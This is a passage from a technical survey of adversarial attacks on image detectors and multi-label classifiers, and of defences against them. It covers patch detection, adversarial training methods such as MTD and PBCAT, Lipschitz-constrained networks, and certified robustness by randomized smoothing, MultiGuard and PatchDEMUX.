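where pᵥ is the share of pixels with value v. A window of 16 by 16 pixels that all have the same value has an entropy of 0. If 16 values are equally common, the entropy is 4, and if all 256 pixels differ, it is 8. An optimised patch often looks like colourful noise and has high entropy, so it stands out against a clear sky.

Gravel and leaves also have high entropy. Suppose a patch has an entropy of 7, sky has 2 and gravel 6.5. A threshold of 6 finds the patch in front of the sky but also flags every window of gravel. Raising the threshold to 6.8 removes these false alarms, but an attacker can then evade the search by making the patch slightly smoother.

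A defence that searches for regions unlike their surroundings should work better on an even layer of gravel, because each part of the gravel resembles the next. Photographs with many objects are harder for this defence, since a dog on a pavement or a poster on a wall also differs from its surroundings. If the defence blanks out the regions it flags, a false alarm removes a real object from the image.

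An attacker can also adapt the patch to evade a defence that looks for it. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images with their corner patches, and it flagged 98.3% of them. After they added a term to the attack to lower the classifier's score, it flagged only 5.5%. The new patches were nearly as effective against YOLOv2, whose mAP was 57.7 under them and 56.2 under the old ones. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but patches computed to account for the blur lowered it to 53.3.

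In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) designed small patches whose texture matches their surroundings, so that a patch classifier would find them harder to recognise. Busy backgrounds probably help this kind of attack, because a strong pattern stands out less among others.

A tester can measure how clutter affects a patch search using only clean images. The tester groups the images by background entropy and number of objects, then reports how often the search raises an alarm and how many real objects it removes in each group. A single average over the dataset would hide failures on the most cluttered images.

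### Testing the effect of the background

A tester can find out how much a model depends on the background by confining the attack to one region at a time. Three useful masks cover the victim object, the other objects, and the remaining background. The attack is ordinary PGD, except that after each step the tester sets the perturbation to zero outside the mask. Comparing the results for the last two masks separates the influence of other objects from that of texture and empty space.

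The result depends on what "equal budget" means. The damage per unit of budget is about the sum of the absolute gradients over the region for L-infinity, and the L2 norm of the region's gradient for L2 (see the section on image sizes). Suppose the dog covers 10,000 pixel values with a gradient of 0.004 each, and the background covers 500,000 values with a gradient of 0.0002 each.

| Region | Damage per unit of L-infinity budget | Damage per unit of L2 budget |
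|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 0.40 |
| Background | 100 | 0.14 |

The background looks 2.5 times as vulnerable as the dog under an L-infinity budget, but the dog looks almost three times as vulnerable as the background under an L2 budget. Both results are valid, because the L-infinity test measures what an attacker can do by changing the whole region slightly, while the L2 test accounts for the total size of the change. A tester should report both, along with the number of values in each region.

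*ObjectSeeker* (2022) distinguishes between patches over the object, close to it and far from it. It uses these three locations to prove limits on patch attacks, but they also suit ordinary tests. The patch should be the same size in all three, because a large patch far from the object could do more damage than a small one on it.

Swapping the background behind an object tests whether the object is easier to attack in one scene than in another.

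1. Cut out objects along their outlines.
2. Paste each object onto a plain background, a busy texture without objects, a scene with several other objects, and its own original background. The last version shows how much the cutting and pasting alone affects the model.
3. Record the score of each version before the attack.
4. Find the smallest budget that hides the object in each version, with the perturbation covering the whole image.
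5. Repeat step 4 with the perturbation confined to the object.

If the required budget differs between backgrounds only in step 4, the background matters because the attacker can change it. If the difference remains in step 5, the unaltered background also affects the score.

The experiments above partly answer these questions. The corner patch shows that distant pixels can hide an object, but Saha and colleagues didn't test a patch of the same size on the object itself, so their comparison can't show which region is more vulnerable. They pasted objects into new backgrounds to train a model, not to compare attacks on different backgrounds. CAA's comparison with random helpers tests whether plausible labels matter, but the perturbation still covers the whole image.

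Li, Bian and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of location, since they varied the distance between the background patches and the objects, the size of the objects, and the distances between them.

The area an attacker could change seems to have made little difference to SCEME. Li, Zhu and colleagues confined the digital perturbation to the object's box and measured an AUC of 0.94 for detecting wrong labels on VOC, while Yin and colleagues altered the whole image and measured 0.93. The comparison is imperfect because one test scored regions and the other scored whole images.

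For a multi-label classifier, the tester can take object masks from the dataset's boxes or outlines, because the model doesn't output any. The mask must include all objects of the target class. If the mask for an attack on "person" covers only one of two people in the image, the classifier may keep the label because of the other person, and the test would underestimate the damage.

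## Training a model to resist attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer attacks the training images at every step, then updates the parameters so that the model gives the correct answers anyway. Winter and colleagues call it the most effective and most researched defence for detectors. The developer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

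The inner maximization attacks the model at its current parameters, and the outer minimization trains it as usual on the attacked images. Each update changes the parameters, so each batch needs a new attack. A ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack needs ten forward and backward passes before the one that updates the model, so training takes about eleven times as much computation.

For a single-label classifier, L is the error on one label. A detector's developer also has to decide whether the attack should raise the class loss, the box loss or their sum, and how to weight the many objects in an image. Other choices are the type of attack, the share of clean images in training and the initial parameters.

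### When class and box gradients conflict

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang) studied the choice of loss on SSD, a one-stage detector. The class and box predictions share a backbone, so an attack on one also harms the other. A one-step gradient attack on the class loss lowered the overlap between predicted and true boxes, and the same attack on the box loss lowered classification accuracy. But the gradients of the two losses often have opposite signs at the same pixel.

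Suppose an image has two pixel values. The gradient of the class loss is (4, −1) and the gradient of the box loss is (−2, 2). The table shows how one unit step on each value changes the losses.

| Attack on | Step | Class loss | Box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both losses | (+1, +1) | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Class loss | (+1, −1) | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Box loss | (−1, +1) | −5 | +4 | −1 |

The attack on the sum raises the total loss most, but it raises the class loss less than a class attack would and leaves the box loss unchanged. Training only on such images therefore leaves out the worst case for each task. Zhang and Wang's method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), avoids this compromise as follows.

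1. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Take one gradient step that raises the class loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. From the same starting point, take one step that raises the box loss, and clip again.
4. Compute the detector's whole loss on both images and keep the image with the higher loss.
5. Update the parameters on that image.

In the example, step 4 keeps the class attack. For some other images it keeps the box attack, so the detector trains on both kinds. Computing the two extra gradients and comparing the attacks roughly triples the computation needed for training.

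Zhang and Wang trained each version of SSD from scratch on VOC images of 300 by 300 pixels with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) when the attacker has full access to the trained detector.

| Training attack | Clean | DAG | RAP | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
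| Box loss only | 51.9 | 17.2 | 43.6 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

MTD did better than training on the sum in every column, including on clean images. Its advantage over class-loss training was small except against the class-loss attack. The RAP column is weak evidence because RAP targets a proposal network, which SSD lacks, and the detector trained on the sum scored higher under RAP than on clean images.

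Training on one-step attacks is risky because a model can learn to resist a single step and still fail against an attack with many. Zhang and Wang checked for this by increasing the number of PGD steps in attacks on the detectors they had trained on one loss. Those detectors' scores stayed fairly stable, while the standard detector's fell towards zero.

The detector lost a third of its clean mAP. The loss was similar on COCO, where MTD lowered the same detector's clean score from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised its score under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5. Small objects and classes that look alike remained difficult.

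### Many objects, rare classes and clean accuracy

When a photograph contains ten people and one dog, a loss averaged over objects gives the dog one eleventh of the weight. The attack then uses most of its perturbation budget on the people, and the update mostly teaches the detector to keep finding people. Averaging within each class and then across the two classes gives the dog half of the weight and each person a twentieth.

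Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training (CWAT), which Chen, Kung and Chen published in 2021, addresses this imbalance. Winter and colleagues describe it as adding a term for each class to the training loss. Balancing also has a drawback, because a single mislabelled or half-hidden dog now counts as much as ten people. A developer should therefore compare each class's average precision under attack, since mAP can rise while a common and important class gets worse.

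Clean accuracy falls for a different reason. Clean and attacked versions of a photograph produce different features, and the model has to use one set of filters for both. Dong, Wei and Lin designed RobustDet (2022) to reduce this conflict. It uses a discriminator to classify each image as clean or attacked, and "adversarially-aware" convolutions to learn separate features for each kind.

The discriminator is the weak point. Winter and colleagues cite later research which found that it helps mainly against strong perturbations. An attacker can therefore keep the change small enough for the image to pass as clean. The parts that handle clean and attacked images also stay in the detector after training, so they add computation to every detection.

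### Training on stored attack images

Some of the strongest attacks are too slow to run during training. OSFD took 44 seconds per image in the benchmark. At that speed, attacking the 5,000 training images of VOC 2007 in each of 50 passes would take about 127 days on one graphics card.

Winter and colleagues used a procedure that needs less computation. They started with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO and continued training them on attacked VOC images. Each photograph appeared in only one attacked version, usually computed on the original detector. Because the perturbations do not adapt as the detector learns, this procedure does not solve the min-max problem.

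The table gives mAP for YOLOv3. EBAD and CAA are designed to change labels, while OSFD has no specific goal. The numbers after EBAD and CAA are their ε settings.

| Further training on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
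| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA 30 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 73.6 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on EBAD at ε = 50 left a clear weakness against OSFD, and training on OSFD left a smaller one against EBAD at ε = 50. Training on a mix of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD images removed most of both weaknesses and barely reduced clean accuracy. Winter and colleagues conclude that the best training set combines strong attacks that have different goals. The same mix worked on Faster R-CNN, though clean mAP there fell further, from 80.4 after training on clean VOC images to 74.3.

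Small differences in these results mean little. Clean mAP was 74.1, 71.8 and 73.5 when OSFD images made up 25%, 50% and 100% of the training set. The dip at 50% has no obvious cause, so repeated runs probably differ by a point or two. The gain from 53.5 to 64.8 against EBAD is far larger than that variation, but the half-point loss on clean images is smaller.

Winter and colleagues also recommend using only attacked images. That advice fits CAA, where cutting the share of attacked images to 25% lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. It matters less for OSFD, where the same cut lowered it only from 69.1 to 64.1. (In their breakdown by localisation and class, the rows for the two unequal mixes of OSFD and EBAD seem to have changed places, since they contradict the mAP table.)

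### Whether the test attacks were new

These scores look much better than those of Zhang and Wang, whose hardened detector kept an mAP of about 30. This is probably because Winter and colleagues did not compute their attacks against the hardened detectors. They write that they tested these detectors against the same set of attacks as the original ones, and they do not mention computing the attacks again.

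The scores also suggest that the CAA images were not computed on the hardened parameters. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.9 on CAA images at ε = 10 and 73.5 on clean images. CAA computes its perturbations on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and it had cut the original YOLOv3 to 12.3. A new CAA attack on the hardened parameters would probably not raise the detector's score above its clean score.

If the adversarial images were made by attacking the original YOLOv3, the experiment is a transfer test with that model as the surrogate and its hardened copy as the target. It measures protection against an attacker who has only the original, which is realistic when a company adapts a public detector and keeps the result private. The test does not show how well the hardened model resists an attacker who has its parameters.

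Attacks can do much more damage when computed on the target detector than when transferred from others. Zhang and Wang's hardened SSD scored 48.0 on clean images and 28.5 on DAG images computed on the SSD itself. On DAG images transferred from five other detectors, it scored between 49.1 and 49.5, slightly above its clean score. Those detectors differed from the SSD in design or backbone, so the comparison is only a rough guide to YOLOv3.

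The detector that continued training on clean VOC images also improved against EBAD, although it had no defence. Part of that gain may come from old attack images that no longer fitted its parameters. This detector is therefore the fair baseline for the hardened versions. Against EBAD at 10, training on OSFD added 25 points over this baseline, compared with 52 over the original detector.

A tester should rerun every attack on each hardened detector, with at least as many steps as before. If the full test set takes too long, a few hundred photographs would be enough to reveal a drop of 20 points.

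### Starting from a robust backbone

Most developers start a detector from a backbone trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs. Li, Chen and Hu (2025) started from one trained on adversarial examples and left the detector's design unchanged. Winter and colleagues report that this significantly improved robustness. This is plausible because ImageNet has far more photographs than VOC for learning robust features, and a backbone that already has those features needs less correction later.

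Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report results for this method, which they call AdvOD, in *PBCAT*. (They are not the team behind SCEME.) They tested Faster R-CNN detectors trained on COCO against three attacks that hide people from detectors. AdvPatch is a printable patch, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers a person's clothes, and AdvCaT is a camouflage-like pattern. The attacker had full access to each detector. The table gives average precision for people at an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5.

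| Training | Clean, photographs | AdvPatch | Clean, rendered people | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

MTD and AdvOD both trained against small changes to the whole image. AdvOD did better in every column, and by 29 points against AdvTexture. The backbone probably accounts for part of this, but the two methods also differ in other training settings. Neither method trained against the kinds of attack used in these three tests. A cleaner test would be to train the same detector twice, once from a standard backbone and once from a robust one, with all other settings the same.

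The gain also depends on the detector. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, AdvOD lowered average precision under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9, so a detector that resists faint changes across an image may not resist a patch.

### Training against patches and clothing

The last row of the table shows PBCAT, which trains on patches and whole-image noise together. Several objects in a photograph may each carry a patch, so searching for the worst location of every patch would be very slow. PBCAT uses the gradient to choose the locations instead.

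1. For each true object, decide with a probability of 50% whether it receives a patch.
2. Draw the patch's location at random, usually near the centre of the box. With a fixed location, the detector could learn to find the box by looking for the patch.
3. Make the patch a square whose side is 28% of the box's diagonal, and divide it into 8 by 8 cells.
4. Compute the gradient once, and keep the half of the cells where it is largest on average.
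5. Allow pixel values in those cells to change by up to 64/255, and all values in the image to change by up to 4/255.
6. Use the same backward pass to update both the perturbation and the detector's parameters, and repeat this eight times on each batch.

For a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the square is 63 pixels wide and covers 20% of the box. Keeping half of the cells reduces the coverage to 10%. Step 6 uses "free" adversarial training, which brings the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

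Training on square patches alone failed. Average precision under AdvPatch was 35.4, below the 37.3 of a standard detector. Adding whole-image noise raised it to 72.8, but this combination scored only 24.9 and 19.5 against the two clothing attacks, which is worse than AdvOD without any patches. Choosing the cells by gradient made the difference for clothing, with scores of 63.3 and 56.4. (Li and colleagues give the AdvTexture score of the full method as 60.2 in some places and 63.3 in others.)

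Larger patches did not help either. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch's side length, average precision under AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 24.6, in a version with 16 cells. They suspect that such a patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn anything from the rest.

Li and colleagues also tested ten defences that do not use adversarial training, most of which search for the patch or filter out its effects. They name SAC as the best of these against AdvPatch, with a score of 57.1, but in their table Jedi, which searches for high-entropy regions, scores 64.4, which is also higher than AdvOD's score. None of the ten scored above 6.0 against the two clothing attacks.

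PBCAT's advantage was smaller on other detectors. On FCOS, its average precision under AdvPatch was 58.0, compared with 53.9 for standard training. On DN-DETR, a transformer detector, PBCAT raised average precision under AdvPatch from 2.4 to 56.3, but its score under AdvTexture was only 16.8. Most of the tests concern people, so a developer who needs to protect other classes should repeat the tests on those classes. On all COCO classes, with one patch on every object, PBCAT's average precision was 37.8, about 6 points above AdvOD's.

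### Limiting how far the output can move

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the attacks that its developer chose. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead restrict the network's design so that small changes to an image cannot cause large changes inside it. A function g is L-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every x and δ, with L2 norms on both sides. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on L, and an earlier section showed how quickly it grows with depth. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product stays at 1. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD on this principle.

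1. Turn the weights of each convolution into a matrix M and divide it by its spectral norm, so that it stretches no input.
2. Replace M by 1.5 M − 0.5 M MᵀM several times. This moves every singular value towards 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.
3. Replace the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with GroupSort, which only sorts values within small groups.
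4. Replace maximum pooling with the square root of the sum of squares in each window. One layer with overlapping windows keeps maximum pooling, and it can triple a change.
5. Apply the same limits to the part that predicts classes, but leave the part that predicts boxes unrestricted.
6. Train with the class loss CE(τ · f(x), y) / τ, where CE is the cross-entropy and f(x) the class scores.

Step 2 matters because dividing by the spectral norm alone limits only the largest singular value. The smaller ones would still shrink the signal and the gradients at every layer. In step 6, a smaller τ makes the detector more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Training takes about twice as long as for a normal SSD, but detection takes no longer because the trained weights can be used in ordinary convolutions.

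On VOC, LipSSD had a clean mAP of 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the standard SSD. A looser version, SLipSSD, reached 65.1 by rescaling the output of each convolution, which raises the Lipschitz constant. Under a class-loss attack with an L2 budget of 3, the standard SSD scored 1.8, SLipSSD 7.4 and LipSSD 16.6.

Lébé and colleagues then combined SLipSSD with MTD, using attacks with an L2 budget of 1 in training and 5 in testing. The table gives mAP on VOC.

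| SSD version | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | TOG, vanishing | TOG, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| MTD, batch normalisation | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| MTD, no batch normalisation | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

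Adversarial training without the design limits beat SLipSSD without adversarial training on every attack, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Combining SLipSSD with adversarial training did slightly worse than adversarial training alone on the two attacks that MTD uses in training, and better on the rest. The headline gain of 15 points was against mislabelling attacks, and the gain against vanishing attacks was 1.6 points.

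A simpler change, dropping batch normalisation (a layer that rescales features using the statistics of each batch), produced the largest improvement in the table. It raised MTD's clean mAP by 17.5 points and also raised its score under every attack. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the optimiser changed as well. Either way, some of Zhang and Wang's loss in clean accuracy may be due to their training setup and not to robustness itself.

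The budgets in these tests are fairly small. On a 300 by 300 image, an L2 budget of 5 spread evenly changes each value by about 2.4/255, whereas Zhang and Wang's budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 16. The difference is greater on the KITTI driving scenes, where Lébé and colleagues used 1024 by 1024 images and an L2 budget of 1. Spread evenly, that budget changes each value by about 0.14/255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

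LipSSD did well under that budget on KITTI. Its mAP was 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under the class-loss attack, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for the standard SSD. On LARD, a collection of aerial views of airport runways, the same attack cut LipSSD's mAP from 94.8 to 22.4. Most LARD images contain one very small runway, and an attacker can concentrate an L2 budget on it.

The method gives no guarantee for the complete detector, because it does not restrict the box predictions and non-maximum suppression (NMS) follows them. It also cannot use a pretrained robust backbone, because the pretrained weights do not meet the limits in steps 1 and 2.

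### Multi-label classifiers

Zhang and Wang point out that a detector becomes a multi-label classifier if one ignores the positions of the objects. The min-max formula then needs one loss per label:

min over θ of: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(x + δ, θ, yᵢ) ]

where ℓᵢ is the error on label i and wᵢ its weight. All labels share one perturbation, so an attack on the sum faces the same compromise as class and box losses do in a detector. It also wastes part of the budget on labels that are already wrong, as Yang, Han and Zhang found.

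A classifier can resist every attack that adds a label by never returning that label, and training is especially likely to produce this behaviour when the label is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training images show a toaster. One classifier recognises toasters, but under attack it misses 30 of them and reports 200 that do not exist, which makes 230 errors. Another always answers "no toaster" and makes only 50 errors, whatever the attacker does. If both kinds of error have equal weight, training favours the second classifier.

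If each missed toaster counts w times, the comparison becomes 30w + 200 against 50w, so the version that still recognises toasters has the lower total whenever w is above 10. Too large a weight would make the classifier report toasters in images that contain none.

The Hamming loss would stay low despite this failure, because "no toaster" is the right answer for 99.5% of the images. The developer should instead compare macro-F1 before and after training, and compare recall for each rare label on clean and attacked images. If recall for a label is zero on clean images too, the classifier has stopped detecting that label rather than become robust on it.

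Zhang and Wang's method for detectors could be adapted to choose the training attack for a multi-label classifier. For each image, the developer could compute one perturbation that hides the labels present and another that adds absent ones, then train on the one with the higher weighted loss. This would keep the many absent labels from outweighing the present ones when the attack is chosen. Because this extrapolates from detectors, the developer should compare it with training on the plain sum of the losses.

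Training can also use relations between labels, as in two methods from an earlier section. Melacci and colleagues penalize predictions that break logical rules, and Yang and colleagues use a nuclear-norm penalty.

### An order for the choices

Someone who has to harden a model can take the decisions in the following order, because each one limits the next.

1. **Decide what the attacker can change.** Faint changes to a whole file, a printed patch and patterned clothing need different training. If the attacker can reach only the background, limiting the model's use of context may be enough.
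2. **Train on clean images from the place of use.** This costs little, and the result is the baseline for every defence. Winter and colleagues did it with about 5,000 images.
3. **Choose the starting weights.** For a convolutional detector with a standard backbone, an adversarially trained backbone is a sensible default. A Lipschitz-constrained design means training from scratch, which seems worthwhile mainly for narrow tasks with few classes, such as driving scenes.
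4. **Choose how to produce the attacks.** If the training budget allows two or three times the usual computation, one-step attacks on the current parameters are better than stored images. Stored images should come from strong attacks with different goals, and the developer can compute them again halfway through training.
5. **Set the budget.** Start small and raise it until clean accuracy reaches the lowest level that the application can accept. Settings such as batch normalisation deserve a test first, since they may recover more accuracy than a smaller budget would.
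6. **Balance the classes.** Compare results for each class or label, and change the weights if rare ones have got worse.
7. **Attack the finished model.** Compute every test attack again on the final parameters, and include at least one attack that played no part in training.

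## Proving how much an attack can change

Attacking a hardened model shows how well it withstands those particular attacks, but a stronger one may still break it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage, whatever method the attacker uses. The worst possible damage therefore lies between the damage done by the best known attack and the certified limit.

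### Certificates for one label and for many

Many certificates rely on randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the class that wins the most votes. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues (2019) with the proof that the winner stays the same for every perturbation up to a certain L2 norm. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives this radius as

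r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5, "dog" wins at least 90% of the votes and the runner-up gets at most 10%, then the radius is 0.5/2 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof works because a small perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap.

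This certificate works poorly for a multi-label classifier if the tester treats each complete set of labels as one class. Suppose the classifier decides each of 80 labels correctly on 99% of the noisy copies, and the errors are independent. It then gets all 80 right on only 45% of the copies, so the correct set might not win a majority even though each label is very stable. It is more useful to certify that the classifier still predicts at least a certain number of the true labels under attack or, for a detector, that a certain share of the objects keep a box with the right class and enough overlap.

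### MultiGuard: at least e true labels survive

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) proves a limit on how much an attack can change the output of classifiers that return the top k labels.

1. Add Gaussian noise to n copies of the image.
2. Let the base classifier return its k′ highest-scoring labels for each copy.
3. Count how often each label appears, and turn the counts into bounds on its probability.
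4. Return the k labels that appear most often.

The theorem guarantees that at least e of the true labels are among the k returned, for every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most R. If the classifier returned fewer than e true labels, at least k − e + 1 of the returned labels would be wrong. The wrong label ranked k − e + 1 among the wrong labels would then have to outrank the true label ranked e among the true labels. In its simplest form, the theorem uses the one-label formula with this true label as the winner and this wrong label as the runner-up.

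Suppose the noisy copies of the street photograph give person a probability of 0.98, car 0.90, dog 0.60, bicycle 0.30, truck 0.12 and bench 0.05. With σ = 0.5 and three labels per copy and in the final answer, the guarantees are:

| True labels guaranteed | True label that must hold | Wrong label that must not overtake it | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | dog, 0.60 | bicycle, 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | car, 0.90 | truck, 0.12 | 0.61 |
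| 1 | person, 0.98 | bench, 0.05 | 0.92 |

The theorem also bounds several labels together. Suppose the base classifier returns one label per copy, and the true labels, person and car, each appear on 45% of the copies. At a radius of 0.5, an attack could reduce either label to 13%. But it can reduce their combined 90% only to 61%, so at least one of them keeps 30.5% or more. A wrong label that starts at 5% can rise to 26% at most. The joint bound therefore proves that at least one true label stays ahead of the wrong one, which the separate bounds can't prove.

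The table gives results, in percent, for 500 random images from VOC 2007 at a radius of 0.5. The classifier returned three labels per image, using σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Certified precision is e divided by k, and certified recall is e divided by the number of true labels.

| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier certificate, applied to each label separately | 24.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
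| MultiGuard without the joint bounds | 23.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiGuard | 31.3 | 66.4 | 42.6 |

The joint bounds account for all of the improvement over the earlier method. A certified precision of 31.3% means that an average of 0.94 of the three labels returned per image were guaranteed correct. Precision is low partly because most VOC photographs have fewer than three labels. On COCO, Jia and colleagues had the classifier return ten labels, so certified precision could not exceed about a third even if every true label were certified.

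The certificate does not restrict which wrong labels fill the remaining places, so an attacker may be able to make the system report a particular false label without violating the guarantee.

Sampling adds a small chance of error. MultiGuard's bounds hold with 99.9% confidence for all labels of an image together. The number of copies also limits the radius. If the classifier predicts a label on all 1,000 copies of a VOC image, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 0.990. With σ = 0.5, the radius for a classifier that returns one label is then at most about 1.17.

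A larger σ lowers the score without an attack but makes the certified score fall more slowly as the radius grows. A larger k′ does the reverse. Training the base classifier on noisy images improved the certified scores substantially.

### Median smoothing for boxes

A detector returns coordinates as well as classes, and voting cannot determine a coordinate. Averaging the coordinate over the noisy copies gives only a weak guarantee, because a few extreme values can shift an average a long way. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 416 and its average is 208. With σ = 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.36, the certificate for averages guarantees only that the averaged edge stays between 31 and 385 under attack, even if every noisy copy put it at exactly 208.

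Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. They prove that the median under attack lies between two percentiles of the values for the clean image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

For ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the bounds on the median are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If 85% of the noisy copies put the left edge between 205 and 211, with the rest split evenly on either side, no attack within the budget can move the median out of that range. With 2,000 copies, these percentiles are the 150th and 1,850th values in order. Allowing for sampling error at the researchers' chosen confidence level of 99.999% widens the range to about the 100th and 1,900th values.

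Applying this to all four edges of a box gives a range for each. The worst case is whichever of the 16 combinations of extreme edges has the lowest intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. The box is certified if this IoU exceeds 0.5 and the class cannot change. For a true box of 100 by 100 pixels whose edges can each move by 10 pixels, the worst case is a box of 80 by 80, with an IoU of 0.64.

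The harder problem is that the detector may find a different number of boxes on each noisy copy, in a different order. The median of "the third box" means little if that box surrounds the dog on one copy and the car on another. The researchers solve this with the following steps.

1. Remove most of the noise from each copy with a denoising network, and run the detector.
2. Sort the boxes into bins by class and by the cell of a 3 by 3 grid that contains the centre of the box.
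3. Within each bin, order the boxes by the position of their centres, from top to bottom and then from left to right.
4. Fill the empty places at the end of each bin with infinity, so that every copy gives a list of the same length.
5. Take the median and the two percentiles of every number in the list.

If the detector misses the dog on some copies, only the dog's bin changes, so the car keeps its place. Bins help less when objects of one class crowd together. If two people share a cell and the detector misses the first on some copies, the second takes its place, and the numbers for both people mix two boxes.

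The table shows results for YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO images with an L2 budget of 0.36. Average precision is in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Clean images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 48.66 | none |
| Smoothed, no bins, ordered by objectness score | 17.60 | 1.24 |
| Smoothed, no bins, ordered by location | 21.51 | 1.24 |
| Smoothed, both kinds of bin, ordered by location | 32.04 | 4.18 |
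| The same without the denoiser | 9.49 | 0.44 |

Smoothing reduced the detector's clean accuracy by a third, and little of the remaining accuracy is certified. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN scored higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores were only 1.67 and 1.54. The method treats the detector as a black box, so it works with any detector and needs no retraining.

The smoothed detector is probably more robust than the certificate suggests. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that the bound is quite loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so it may have been too weak to show how far recall can fall.

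### PatchDEMUX: one yes-or-no question per label

An L2 certificate of this size does not protect against a patch, because a patch's pixels can change completely. To defend against patches, Jacob and colleagues built PatchDEMUX, which divides the multi-label task into one yes-or-no question per label and defends each with a certified method for single-label classifiers. They chose PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image behind masks, and used it with 36 masks.

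1. Choose the largest patch to defend against, and build the masks so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it lies.
2. Run the classifier on the image behind each mask in turn, and record its answer for every label.
3. For each label, return the answer if all 36 agree.
4. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every mask on top of it in turn. If these 36 answers agree, return that answer.
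5. If no such mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify a label, the tester takes a clean image with known labels and runs the classifier on it with each pair of masks applied. If the classifier predicts that label correctly every time, no single patch of the chosen size can make the defence get it wrong.

The proof relies on one of the 36 masks covering the patch. That mask removes the attacker's pixels, so the model's answer is right and stays right when any other mask is added. If the other masks outvote this mask, it still passes the test in step 4. A mask that gives a wrong answer fails the test, because adding the mask that covers the patch restores the right answer.

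Counting the certified labels gives bounds for the whole image. A present label without a certificate counts as a false negative, and an absent label without one counts as a false positive. Suppose an image has 3 of 80 labels, and the certificate covers 2 of the present labels and 75 of the 77 absent ones. Then:

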